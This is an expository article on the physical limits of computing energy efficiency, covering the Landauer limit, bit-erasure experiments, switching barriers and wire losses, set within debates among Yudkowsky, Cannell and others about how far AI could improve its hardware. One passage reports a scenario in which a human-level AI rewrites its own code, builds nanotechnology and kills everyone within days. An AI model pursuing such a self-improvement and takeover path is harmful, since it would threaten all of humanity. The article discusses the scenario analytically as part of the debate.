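# How Much More Efficient Computing Hardware Could Become: The "Room at the Bottom" Argument and Its Limits

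## The argument and its units of measurement

The "room at the bottom" argument concerns how efficient computers could become. Every computer gives off heat as it works, and the laws of physics set a minimum for some of that heat. Present chips give off far more than the minimum, and proponents of the argument say the human brain does too. They conclude that a good enough designer could get vastly more computing out of the same energy, and some expect advanced AI to be that designer. The argument therefore comes up in debates about how capable AI could become and how fast. Some critics accept the physics but reject the conclusion.

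The argument is named after *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959. The talk dealt mostly with size. Feynman calculated that if the pages of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* were shrunk 25,000 times, all 24 volumes would fit on the head of a pin, and each dot in the pictures would still cover about 1,000 atoms of metal. Storing the text as bits (zeros and ones) inside a solid block would save much more space. He estimated that the world's books filled 24 million volumes, or about 10^15 bits. At roughly 100 atoms per bit, they would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, about the size of the smallest speck of dust the eye can see. Living cells already store information more densely, using about 50 atoms of DNA per bit.

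Computers in 1959 filled rooms. Feynman saw nothing in physics to stop engineers from making the wires 10 to 100 atoms thick and the circuits a few ten-thousandths of a millimetre across. He argued that this would be worth doing by pointing to his own brain, which could recognise a face when no machine could and fit far more elements into a skull than any computer contained. A machine with such abilities built from 1959 parts might have to be the size of the Pentagon. The world might not hold enough germanium for its transistors, signals would take too long to cross it even at the speed of light, and it would need the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, to supply its electricity. That last point is nearly all Feynman said in 1959 about the energy computers use. Later writers adopted his way of reasoning, which was to describe "what could be done if the laws are what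 we think" and leave the manufacturing for later.

### From size to energy

The modern argument is about energy, which is measured in joules. Lifting an apple one metre takes about one joule. A watt is one joule per second, so the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, uses about 20 joules every second.

A single switching step in a computer takes so little energy that physicists compare it with kT, the typical energy of random thermal motion at temperature T, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This motion slowly spreads a drop of ink through still water. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. Lifting an apple one metre takes about one joule, or 2.4 × 10^20 times as much. kT matters because thermal motion can flip a bit by accident unless the energy holding the bit in place is well above kT.

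An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Six orders of magnitude make a factor of a million, the ratio of a kilometre to a millimetre.

Engineers measure a chip's efficiency in FLOP per joule, the number of arithmetic operations it performs for each joule of energy. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many bits each operation uses. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, while a 16-bit version needs about 4,800. A chip can therefore achieve many more FLOP per joule by using lower-precision arithmetic.

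Feynman took up energy in a lecture in Tokyo 26 years after the first one. In *The Computing Machines in the Future*, Feynman (1985) attributed the heat that engineers had to remove from large computers to "very poor engineering". A transistor of that time used 10^9 to 10^10 kT each time it switched. He calculated that 80 kT would be enough for a machine with a billion transistors to run for 30 years without a single thermal error. That left seven to eight orders of magnitude of headroom, meaning the ratio of the efficiency a limit allows to that of an existing device.

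Feynman thought that with parts the size of atoms, the energy per switch could fall by about eleven orders of magnitude. This would take it below kT, which is possible only with reversible computing, whose steps can run backwards so that no bit has to be erased. He explored that idea largely for the pleasure of it, and thought engineers would stay with ordinary irreversible circuits for a very long time. Engineers have since achieved part of the reduction he described. Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to switch a gate in a modern chip at 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules, or roughly 20,000 to 20 million kT.

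### The argument step by step

The argument now runs roughly as follows.

1. Physics sets a floor under the energy of computing. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. This is the Landauer limit.
2. Today's chips and the human brain both work far above that floor.
3. No law of physics forbids closing most of the gap.
4. A better optimiser than evolution or present engineers could close much of it.
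5. AI that ran on the resulting hardware would be much more capable than anything that exists now.

*The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (1985), a Scientific American article by Charles Bennett and Rolf Landauer, concludes that there seems to be no minimum energy required for each logical step. The floor in step 1 applies to erasing information, so a computer that can avoid erasing has an even lower floor, which helps the argument.

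Step 2 needs more care than it usually gets, because some of the energy used above the floor serves a purpose. Bennett (1982) explains in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* that electronic computers dissipate vastly more than kT in order to hold memory in one of two stable states, to keep signals synchronised and at standard strength, and to switch as fast as possible. A designer who wanted to save that energy would have to achieve stability and speed in another way, or accept less of them. Steps 4 and 5 are claims about design, manufacturing and intelligence rather than the physics of computing, so a reader can accept the earlier steps and still doubt both.

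### Yudkowsky's version and Cannell's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long predicted that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, made a version of the argument that others have disputed ever since. He was responding to a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on when human-level AI would arrive. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052, and Yudkowsky rejected her method and expected AI sooner.

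*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) imagines a 1988 conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Yudkowsky's character replies that someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind as powerful as a human one with fewer operations than the brain uses. One reason he gives is that a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not always possible. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, whereas a chip can run a billion steps one after another in a second.

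His other reason is that "biology is simply not that efficient", especially at complicated functions that evolved recently. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel molecule, ATP, may be close to 100% efficient, he writes, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it, so evolution had both the time and the pressure to perfect it. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of membrane before they can fire again. As a result, according to Yudkowsky, the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Since neurons are far older than the "software" of general intelligence, he expects that software to fall short of its optimum by a factor of more than a hundred.

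Yudkowsky gives no calculation for the half-million figure. The passage relies on a rule of thumb that evolution brings old and vital parts close to perfection, but not new, complicated ones. The rule is plausible, but it does not yield a specific figure. The passage also moves from energy per operation to the number of operations a mind needs, although a brain could waste energy on each operation and still need few operations. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky argues that brains and machines use energy in entirely different ways, and on that ground he mocks a forecaster who would expect human-level AI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. He evidently did not think that energy comparisons could date the arrival of AI, and he used this one only to show that the brain is not an upper bound.

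Jacob Cannell, a programmer who had studied neuroscience and machine learning, introduced the phrase "more room at the bottom" to this dispute by listing it among four assumptions behind Yudkowsky's view of AI risk. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) attributes to Yudkowsky a scenario in which a human-level AI rewrites its own code, raises its computing efficiency by many orders of magnitude, develops advanced nanotechnology and kills everyone within days or even hours. Cannell rejected the assumption because he holds that the brain is already near the best that conventional, irreversible hardware can do. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply from the same month, disputes this claim. Cannell reasoned that if the brain's hardware and software leave little to improve, a human-level AI has little room to improve itself.

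A commenter named Habryka answered that the room at the bottom was never a necessary assumption, because an AI could run on a brain the size of a factory or at a much higher clock speed. Energy per operation is only one measure of efficiency. Cannell's earlier essay *Brain Efficiency* also lists operations per unit of area or volume, speed, the number of steps a task takes, and the amount of data needed to learn it.

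### What the argument claims

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that chips could become more energy-efficient, that hardware could become more efficient than the brain, and that someone could build devices that achieve these gains. Cannell roughly holds that chips are still less efficient than the brain, which is itself close to the practical optimum. If so, AI hardware could match the brain's energy efficiency but not exceed it by much. Someone else could believe that hardware could in principle be far more efficient than both today's chips and the brain, but that nobody will ever build the devices needed.

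Sharma (2026) compares the relevant quantities in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. The figures for the B200 and R200 chips are Nvidia's peak values, and Sharma assumes only about 10^12 operations per joule in real use.

| System | What counts as one operation | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer (2024) | 64-bit arithmetic | 6 × 10^10 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 16-bit arithmetic | 4 × 10^12 |
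| Nvidia R200, "Rubin" (2026) | 4-bit arithmetic | 2.5 × 10^13 |
| Human brain | neural events, counted as arithmetic | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 |
| Landauer limit, room temperature | erasing one bit | 3.5 × 10^20 |

Sharma warns against subtracting one row from another to calculate headroom, because one arithmetic operation involves many operations on single bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very lean chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If each switch used only the Landauer minimum energy, the ceiling would be about 10^17 to 10^19 4-bit operations per joule, and the headroom above the R200 would be roughly four to six orders of magnitude instead of about seven.

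The brain's row has the same problem, but worse, because there is no agreed definition of a neural operation. Estimates of the brain's speed run from 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second. Sharma's middle value puts the brain's efficiency about six orders of magnitude below the Landauer limit. This is close to Yudkowsky's half a million, but it is weak independent support because it treats one neural event as equivalent to one erased bit. If each event were equivalent to a hundred erasures, the headroom would be a hundred times smaller.

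Past progress gives some reason to think engineers could use this headroom. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one useful operation took about 100 joules in the 1940s and takes picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on modern AI chips, a fall of more than 12 orders of magnitude. But progress has slowed, and Ho and colleagues cite studies in which efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. The physical limit does not show how much further engineers will get. Sharma treats it as a logical ceiling, not a target, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on the Landauer scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

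### What kind of limit

Writers on both sides also use the word "limit" for different things. A fundamental limit follows from the laws of physics and applies to every possible device. In his Tokyo lecture, Feynman said he knew of only three for computers: parts cannot be smaller than atoms, signals cannot travel faster than light, and a computation must waste more energy to finish sooner. The Landauer limit is also fundamental for any machine that erases bits.

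Other limits apply to only one technology. Ho and colleagues calculated that CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all present processors, could reach a maximum of about 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, some 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. They assumed that a transistor dissipates its stored energy whenever it switches, and they excluded reversible devices. A different kind of device could exceed that maximum without breaking any law of physics. Feynman compared such limits to the sound barrier, which stopped propeller aircraft but not aircraft designed for supersonic flight. Michael Frank, an engineer who advocates reversible computing, similarly calls the near-term limits facing chipmakers "not truly fundamental" in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*. He adds that some of the assumed limits on energy efficiency lack a rigorous proof.

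Practical limits come from what factories can make and what customers will pay for. Feynman described a circuit that would reuse the energy of each signal, but conceded that it needed inductors (small coils), which are very hard to make on a silicon chip.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the energy floor of CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), or 10^13 operations per joule, without giving a number of bits. This looks more like a practical limit of current 16-bit chips than a fundamental one. Ho and colleagues give a figure of about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation today. At 4 bits, Nvidia's R200 already exceeds 10^13 operations per joule, at least on the company's peak figures, and Ho and colleagues put the ceiling nearly 500 times higher than 10^13.

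## The energy needed to erase or switch one bit

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed what is now called the Landauer limit. Its value, kT ln 2 per erased bit, follows from a thought experiment with a single gas molecule in a box.

### Where kT ln 2 comes from

The box has a removable wall down the middle. A molecule in the left half stands for 0 and a molecule in the right half for 1. Heat can pass freely between the box and the room, which stays at temperature T. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0, so the molecule has to end up on the left. The steps have to be the same whichever side it started on.

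One way to do this is to pull out the wall, so that the molecule can move through the whole box, and then slowly push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle. The molecule keeps striking the piston, exerting a pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume it can move in. Adding up the pressure times the change in volume as V shrinks to half its original size gives a total work of kT ln 2, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The room keeps the temperature at T throughout, so the molecule's average energy doesn't change, and all the work goes into the room as heat.

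The second law of thermodynamics prevents any mechanism from doing better. The entropy of a system with several equally likely states is k times the logarithm of their number. Before the reset, the molecule could be in either half, so the bit's entropy is k ln 2. Afterwards it can be in only one, so the entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the room's entropy must rise by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, note that the same reasoning covers any operation whose output does not reveal its input. An AND gate is an example, since three pairs of inputs give the output 0.

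They also give the minimum energy for a reset that succeeds with probability p, which is kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. At p = 50% this is zero, because the procedure has erased nothing. At 80% it is 0.19 kT, and it reaches the full kT ln 2 only when the reset never fails.

The philosopher of science John Norton rejects the derivation. In *Hot Mess*, he argues that a memory device is in only one state before erasure and one afterwards, so erasure has to change the device's state but does not have to reduce the number of states available to it. He attributes that reduction to the procedure that Landauer and his successors chose, in which the barriers drop and the device wanders at random. Norton is right that the molecule is always in one particular half. But a machine can use this fact only if some other part of it depends on which half the molecule is in. That part then holds a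 copy of the bit, which the machine must also erase.

### Measuring the heat of one erasure

The heat from erasing one bit is extremely hard to measure directly, so most experimenters track a small particle as known forces push it, and use its path to calculate how much work the forces did.

A group in Lyon published the first such test in 2012, and Bérut and colleagues later described it in full. Their memory was a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, creating two "wells" that attracted the bead, with an energy barrier between them. The left well stood for 0 and the right well for 1. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. The longer they took, the less heat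 the bead gave off. They extrapolated that an infinitely slow erasure would release 0.72 kT of heat, close to the predicted 0.69 kT.

At least 5% of the time, the erasure failed because the bead slipped back into the wrong well before the barrier was up again. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of such experiments, attributes these failures to the researchers' limited control over the shape of the wells. The reported averages include only runs in which the push had brought the bead to the correct side. The heat released varied widely between runs. Some runs released less than the Landauer limit, and in some the bead absorbed heat from the water. This is consistent with the theory, since the limit applies only to the average.

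Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. A camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, and every 10 milliseconds a computer set the voltages on nearby electrodes to produce the force that a pair of wells would exert at that position. This let the researchers choose almost any shape for the wells, and they used a barrier of 13 kT. Erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work in the slow limit. They then lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but without pushing the particle to one side, so it could end up in either well, just as it could have started in either. This took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Moving the barrier therefore takes almost no work, and the heat comes from reducing two possibilities to one. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reports a matching result from an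 electrical circuit, where moving charge across a resistor without erasing information took much less energy than kT ln 2.

Other groups have since come close to the limit with nanomagnets and quantum systems. Erasing a memory with unequal wells can take less than kT ln 2 of energy, because resetting the particle to the larger well restricts it less. This is only an apparent exception to the limit, because moving the particle into the smaller well takes correspondingly more energy, which cancels the saving over a full cycle of use.

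None of these figures include the energy used by the apparatus. Jun and colleagues consider it an advantage of their method that it excludes the energy used by the computer, camera and lighting. In the Lyon experiment, the laser ran at 15 milliwatts or more, so it emitted at least 4 × 10^19 kT during a ten-second erasure to save a fraction of one kT in the bead. The experiments confirm the limit for the memory itself, but they do not show that a whole machine could operate anywhere near it.

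### Why fast erasure costs more

Bérut and colleagues fitted a formula to their data in which the heat released by an erasure equals 0.69 kT plus 8.15 kT divided by the duration in seconds. By this formula, an erasure lasting 40 seconds releases about 0.9 kT, and one lasting 5 seconds releases about 2.3 kT.

The extra heat comes from friction. Dragging a particle through a fluid takes a force proportional to its speed, and the heat released is that force times the distance. Covering the same distance in half the time doubles the speed, and with it the heat from friction. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least possible cost for a memory of this kind. If x^2 is the variance of the particle's position (roughly the square of its distance from the midpoint), D measures how quickly the particle diffuses, and t is the duration, the minimum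 lies between

kT [ln 2 + x^2/(2Dt)] and kT [ln 2 + 2x^2/(Dt)].

The lower value applies to very fast erasure. The method that uses the least energy is then to push the particle just past the midpoint and let it settle into the well on its own. This halves the distance and cuts the friction heat by a factor of four, because that heat is proportional to the square of the distance. In the earlier experiments, the heat above kT ln 2 was three to six times the optimum.

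The extra heat depends on the square of the distance, so slowness is much less of a problem for small devices. If D stayed the same, a memory a thousand times smaller could erase a bit a million times faster for the same extra heat. Erasure takes seconds with beads in water, but the Landauer limit does not require it to be that slow.

Lower friction also reduces the work needed for erasure, and if friction is low enough, even very fast erasure need not take much more work than slow erasure. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a tiny beam vibrating in air about 1,090 times a second, with a barrier of 12.5 kT. A simple procedure lasting around a fifth of a second came within 1% of the Landauer limit. For faster erasures, the researchers trained a neural network on a simulation of the beam to find better ways to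 move the wells. When the whole erasure lasted a single swing, the network's procedure needed a quarter of the work of the simple one and failed less than about 1% of the time, whereas the simple one had become unreliable. At such speeds the beam has no time to pass heat to the air, so it warms up as erasure reduces the number of states it can be in. For a beam with almost no friction, this raises the minimum work from 0.69 kT to 1 kT.

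In ordinary memory chips, however, slower erasure produces more heat. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) reports measurements on real memory cells in which the heat increased in proportion to the duration of the erasure. This is probably because the cells leak current for as long as they are on, so they leak more during a slower operation.

### How high the barrier must be

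A computer must also hold its bits reliably between erasures. If a barrier of energy E separates 0 from 1, the chance that thermal motion carries a particle over it on any one attempt is about exp(−E/kT). In the Lyon experiment, the bead typically jumped after 10 seconds when the barrier was 2.2 kT, and after about 3,000 seconds when it was a little above 8 kT.

Engineers usually give barrier energies in electronvolts (eV). At 300 kelvin (27 °C), kT is 0.0259 eV, and the formula gives the following error rates.

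| Barrier energy | In units of kT | Chance of an error per switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 eV | 3.9 | 2 × 10^-2 |
| 0.5 eV | 19 | 4 × 10^-9 |
| 1 eV | 39 | 2 × 10^-17 |
| 1.5 eV | 58 | 6 × 10^-26 |
| 2.1 eV (Feynman's 80 kT) | 80 | 2 × 10^-35 |

A processor needs the low error rates in the lower rows because it switches so often. At 1 eV per switching, one watt supports about 6 × 10^18 switchings a second, so an error rate of 2 × 10^-17 would mean about a hundred errors every second. Reducing that to one error every few weeks requires an error rate of around 10^-25, which takes about 1.5 eV per switching.

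*Brain Efficiency* assigns an error rate of 10^-25 to a barrier of 1 eV, but the simple formula gives a rate more than a hundred million times higher. From his lower rate, Cannell estimates that a graphics chip built from the smallest possible transistors and run at about 1 volt would make two errors a month. The discrepancy matters less to his argument than its size suggests, because the error rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises. Raising the barrier by half, to 1.5 eV, would give the reliability he had in mind. His figure of roughly 1 eV for a reliable bit is therefore somewhat low, but it is the right order of magnitude.

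### Whether a computer must lose the barrier energy

One electronvolt is about 56 times the Landauer limit, which is 0.018 eV at room temperature. One of the main disputes between Cannell and the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, who wrote *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, was whether a computer has to lose the full electronvolt each time it switches a bit.

Cannell wrote in *Brain Efficiency* that the kT ln 2 figure applies only "at the useless limit of 50% success/error probability or infinite transition time". He said a useful computer would need far more energy, citing Landauer, Frank, and the semiconductor researchers Victor Zhirnov and Ralph Cavin. The discussion under DaemonicSigil's reply gives Cavin's minimum as 0.5 eV for a connection and 1.7 eV for a memory cell.

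The way ordinary chips work supports this view. In a CMOS circuit, a 1 is an electric charge on a wire. To change it to a 0, a transistor connects the wire to ground, and the charge drains away, turning all its energy into heat. The charge needs enough energy to stand out from thermal noise, so the circuit loses the same energy that made the bit reliable.

DaemonicSigil replied that this describes one way of building a computer, not a law of physics. Frank assumes in one section of his paper that a device loses the whole bit energy, but in the next section he explains that a device can recover part of it. According to DaemonicSigil, the device has to lose only kT ln 2, however reliable the bit is. The barrier has to be high while the computer is using the bit. Errors no longer matter during erasure, so the machine can then lower the barrier, move the particle and raise the barrier again.

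Jun and colleagues did this with a barrier 13 kT high, and in the slow limit they lost 0.71 kT. By their fitted formula, an erasure lasting 37 seconds would lose about 1.3 kT, still only a tenth of the barrier. A reliable computer would need a barrier three to five times higher, but the calculation by Proesmans and colleagues suggests that this would make little difference to the heat, because their upper bound of ln 2 plus a friction term holds even when the barrier is infinitely high. A higher barrier makes a bit more reliable without raising the minimum heat of erasing it, provided that the machine can reshape the wells freely and without using energy to do so.

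Cannell's statement about 50% errors is therefore physically wrong. The minimum energy is zero for an erasure that succeeds half the time and kT ln 2 for one that always succeeds. He is right that reaching exactly kT ln 2 would take infinite time, but an erasure that takes finite time can come close.

The order in which a machine changes the wells also affects how much heat erasure releases. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) shows that if the sequence of changes is the same forwards and backwards in time, the minimum heat grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Reliable erasure with little heat therefore requires a sequence that differs in reverse. Jun and colleagues used such a sequence when they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. In reverse, it would start by tilting the wells instead of lowering the barrier.

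For existing electronics, the best evidence is on Cannell's side. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), Shimizu, Chida and colleagues measured erasure in a silicon version of the cell used in most computer memory, which stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. Their device could count individual electrons. Making errors rarer always made erasure less efficient, and the cell never reached the Landauer limit, even when given as much time as it needed. This is because the cell has only one energy well. Changing the voltage shifts the well but cannot split it in two, so the stored charge is out of balance as soon as erasure begins. As the charge returns to balance, it releases the same amount of heat at any speed. A more reliable bit needs charge levels that are further apart, so erasing it releases more heat. Shimizu and colleagues expect the constraint to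 apply to much of modern electronics, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors.

The two writers ended up agreeing more than their posts suggest. DaemonicSigil agreed that present technology has to lose about 1 eV per bit, and Cannell conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. But Cannell still insisted that kT ln 2 was achievable only with near-infinite time and reliability too low to be useful. DaemonicSigil has the stronger argument on that point.

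Both figures are valid limits, but they apply to different machines. Irreversible circuits at room temperature need at least about 1 to 1.5 eV per switching, while the minimum set by physics alone is kT ln 2 per erased bit. Using the higher figure lowers the ceiling from 3.5 × 10^20 bit operations per joule to about 6 × 10^18 or slightly less. This lower ceiling should be used to forecast the successors of today's chips. Anyone making a claim about what any future designer could build should use the higher ceiling, but would then have to explain how the machine recovers its signal energy, for instance by letting charge flow gradually back to the power supply instead of to ground.

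### Quantum limits on speed

Quantum mechanics also limits computers. Markov (2014) writes in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out computing with zero energy, and that faster computation requires more energy. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin made this precise in 1998. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible level takes at least h/(4E) to change into a state fully distinguishable from its current one, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. It can therefore make at most 4E/h such changes per second.

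The energy in this formula is what the system contains, and none of it has to be given off as heat. A pendulum is a rough analogy, since it needs energy to swing but would lose none in a vacuum with a perfect bearing. The Margolus–Levitin limit therefore sets a maximum number of steps per second, not a minimum amount of heat.

A bit that holds 1 eV could change state about 10^15 times a second under this limit, several hundred thousand times a processor's clock rate. Erasure seems to have a similar speed limit. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a bit stored in a single quantum level and found signs that the shortest possible erasure takes about ħ/kT, where ħ is h divided by 2π. At room temperature this is 25 femtoseconds, about one ten-thousandth of a typical processor's clock cycle.

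Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied the Margolus–Levitin limit to a whole computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). He imagined a one-kilogram laptop that used all the energy in its mass (E = mc^2) for computing. It could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, roughly 35 orders of magnitude more than a current AI chip, but it would be a ball of plasma and radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. No machine built from ordinary solid matter could come near these speeds, and heat, materials and wiring would constrain its design long before the Margolus–Levitin limit did.

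## The energy needed to move a bit along a wire

After a transistor switches, the result has to travel to other transistors, and on a modern chip this usually takes more energy than the switching. Cannell argued that the losses in ordinary wires are already close to their minimum, which would rule out much of the possible improvement in efficiency. His critics replied that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, and that chips lose so much energy in their wires because transistors need a high voltage.

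### Why charging a wire takes energy

A wire that holds a 1 is charged to a voltage V, for example 0.5 volts. The wire and the metal around it act as a capacitor, and the capacitance, C, is the charge needed per volt. Charging the wire stores ½CV² of energy and turns the same amount into heat. The stored energy is lost when the wire discharges, so a full cycle uses CV².

Shrinking a wire and its surroundings together hardly changes the wire's capacitance per unit length. Miller (2016), in *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications*, explains that capacitance per unit length depends on their proportions, not their size. A coaxial cable one centimetre thick has a capacitance of about 1.5 picofarads per centimetre (pF/cm). Chip wires spaced 80 nanometres apart are about 100,000 times smaller but have a similar capacitance, about 2 pF/cm. Ho and colleagues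 found that industry figures stayed near 2 pF/cm from 2007 to 2022, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projects no decrease over the following 15 years. Better insulating materials could lower the capacitance by a factor of four at most, and many are too brittle for chip manufacturing.

A wire one millimetre long has a capacitance of 0.2 pF. At 0.5 volts, a full cycle of charging and discharging it dissipates 0.2 pF × (0.5 V)² = 50 femtojoules (fJ). Each change of the bit, in either direction, dissipates half of that, or 25 fJ. In a random string of bits, each bit differs from the last one only half the time, so the average is 12.5 fJ per bit. This is about three million kT, whereas a reliable switch needs only 40 to 60 kT. Published figures for wire energy often differ by a factor of two or four because some authors count cycles and others count changes or bits.

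Miller cites an estimate that charging a wire three times as long as a transistor is wide takes as much energy as switching the transistor. Almost every signal travels further than that. By his figures, sending a bit 10 millimetres across a chip took about 600 fJ, while a 64-bit multiplication and addition took about 100 fJ per bit. The difference is even larger between chips. Storing a bit in a memory cell takes about 10 fJ, but reading it from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules (pJ), or 500 times as much, and nearly all of that energy goes into moving the bit.

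Long wires also need extra circuits. The time to charge a plain wire grows with the square of its length, so designers divide long wires into sections with amplifiers between them. Miller reports that these amplifiers make up 50–80% of the gates on some chips. Partly because of such overheads, *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) models the energy per bit as proportional to distance raised to a power between 1 and 3, instead of to distance itself.

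In measurements from 2004, about half of a processor's switching energy went to its wires, and Ho and colleagues think the share has probably grown since. The energy is proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage saves more than shortening the wire by the same proportion. For decades engineers lowered the voltage with each generation of smaller transistors. They have largely had to stop, because a transistor that works at too low a voltage leaks current when it is supposed to be off.

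### Cannell's tile model

Cannell derived wire energy differently, and summarised his reasoning for Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). In his account, every computer consists of simpler computers, down to "tiles" a few nanometres across that cannot practically get any smaller. Some tiles compute, while interconnect tiles pass a bit unchanged to the next tile.

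A wire is then a row of interconnect tiles. Each tile has to hold the bit reliably against thermal noise, and in an irreversible machine each tile loses the energy it uses to do so. Cannell took this energy to be about 1 eV, his figure for a reliable switch. He set the length of a tile at about one nanometre, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with that energy. A millimetre contains a million tiles, so moving a bit one millimetre should take about a million electronvolts, or 160 fJ, which Cannell rounded to 100 fJ. He thought complex error correction might allow 0.1 eV per tile, or about 10 fJ per millimetre.

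Real chips fall in or near this range. Miller's 600 fJ for a 10-millimetre wire is 60 fJ per millimetre, and the example above gives 12.5 fJ. Cannell considered the match strong evidence for his model and concluded that ordinary wires have little room for improvement. He made an exception for light and superconductors, which can carry a signal without losing its energy, but considered optical parts too large for a chip and superconductors impractical.

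Cannell's tile model and the capacitor formula agree only at certain voltages. For a wire of 2 pF/cm at 1 volt, ½CV² is 100 fJ per millimetre, which is exactly Cannell's figure. At 0.1 volts, the formula gives 1 fJ per millimetre, while Cannell's model gives 10 fJ. The model's match with the losses of chips that run at close to 1 volt therefore does not show whether much lower losses are possible.

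### Byrnes's objections

The physicist Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, argues that the thermodynamic minimum for moving a bit is zero. He points out that all the digital information on Earth travels around the Sun every year using almost no energy. Moving a bit erases nothing, so the Landauer limit does not apply. Byrnes grants that receiving a bit reliably might take up to about 20 kT, but this energy would be the same for any distance.

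Cannell's model treats a wire as a series of copying steps. Byrnes considers a wire 100 micrometres long in which the voltage at one end rises smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal moving at a good fraction of the speed of light crosses the wire in about a picosecond, a hundredth of the rise time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once. Neighbouring sections never hold different bits, so there is no old bit to overwrite.

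Byrnes also rejects the use of the electron's wavelength, because a wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit length determine how it behaves in a circuit. Two wires that match in these three quantities will lose the same energy, even if one metal has many electrons with low mobility and the other has a few with high mobility. A limit that depended on the details of the electrons would contradict this.

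Byrnes himself attributes the losses to a mismatch of voltages. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, because the energy barrier for a single electron has to be around 20 kT. A signal in a wire only has to stand out from electrical noise. For a wire with an impedance of 50 to 100 ohms, Byrnes puts the noise at frequencies up to 3 gigahertz at a few hundredths of a millivolt, so a signal 20 times stronger needs only about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the same voltage for transistors and wires, so their wires run at about 700 times the voltage they need. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about half a million times as much energy as necessary, which Byrnes rounds to six orders of magnitude.

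That figure is too high for short wires. Thermal motion makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate by about √(kT/C), so shorter wires, which have less capacitance, are noisier. For a one-millimetre wire the fluctuation is 0.14 millivolts, and a signal 20 times stronger needs about 3 millivolts. A wire one micrometre long needs about 90 millivolts, which would reduce the energy by only a factor of about 30 compared with 500 millivolts, unless a slow receiver averages out some of the noise. Most wires on a chip are short, so the typical saving would be far below six orders of magnitude. But this calculation supports Byrnes on the main point, because the energy of a signal 20 times stronger than the noise is about 200 kT whatever the length of the wire.

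Byrnes calls the tile model's success a coincidence that dimensional analysis makes less surprising. His own estimate from the capacitor formula, about 11 fJ per millimetre, is also close to real chips. The two methods agree because Cannell's assumption of one electron per nanometre at one volt gives a capacitance of 1.6 pF/cm, close to a real wire's. The strength of the electric force determines both numbers. Two electrons one nanometre apart have an energy of about 1.4 eV, so a model with these values will give roughly the right capacitance even if its picture of a wire is wrong.

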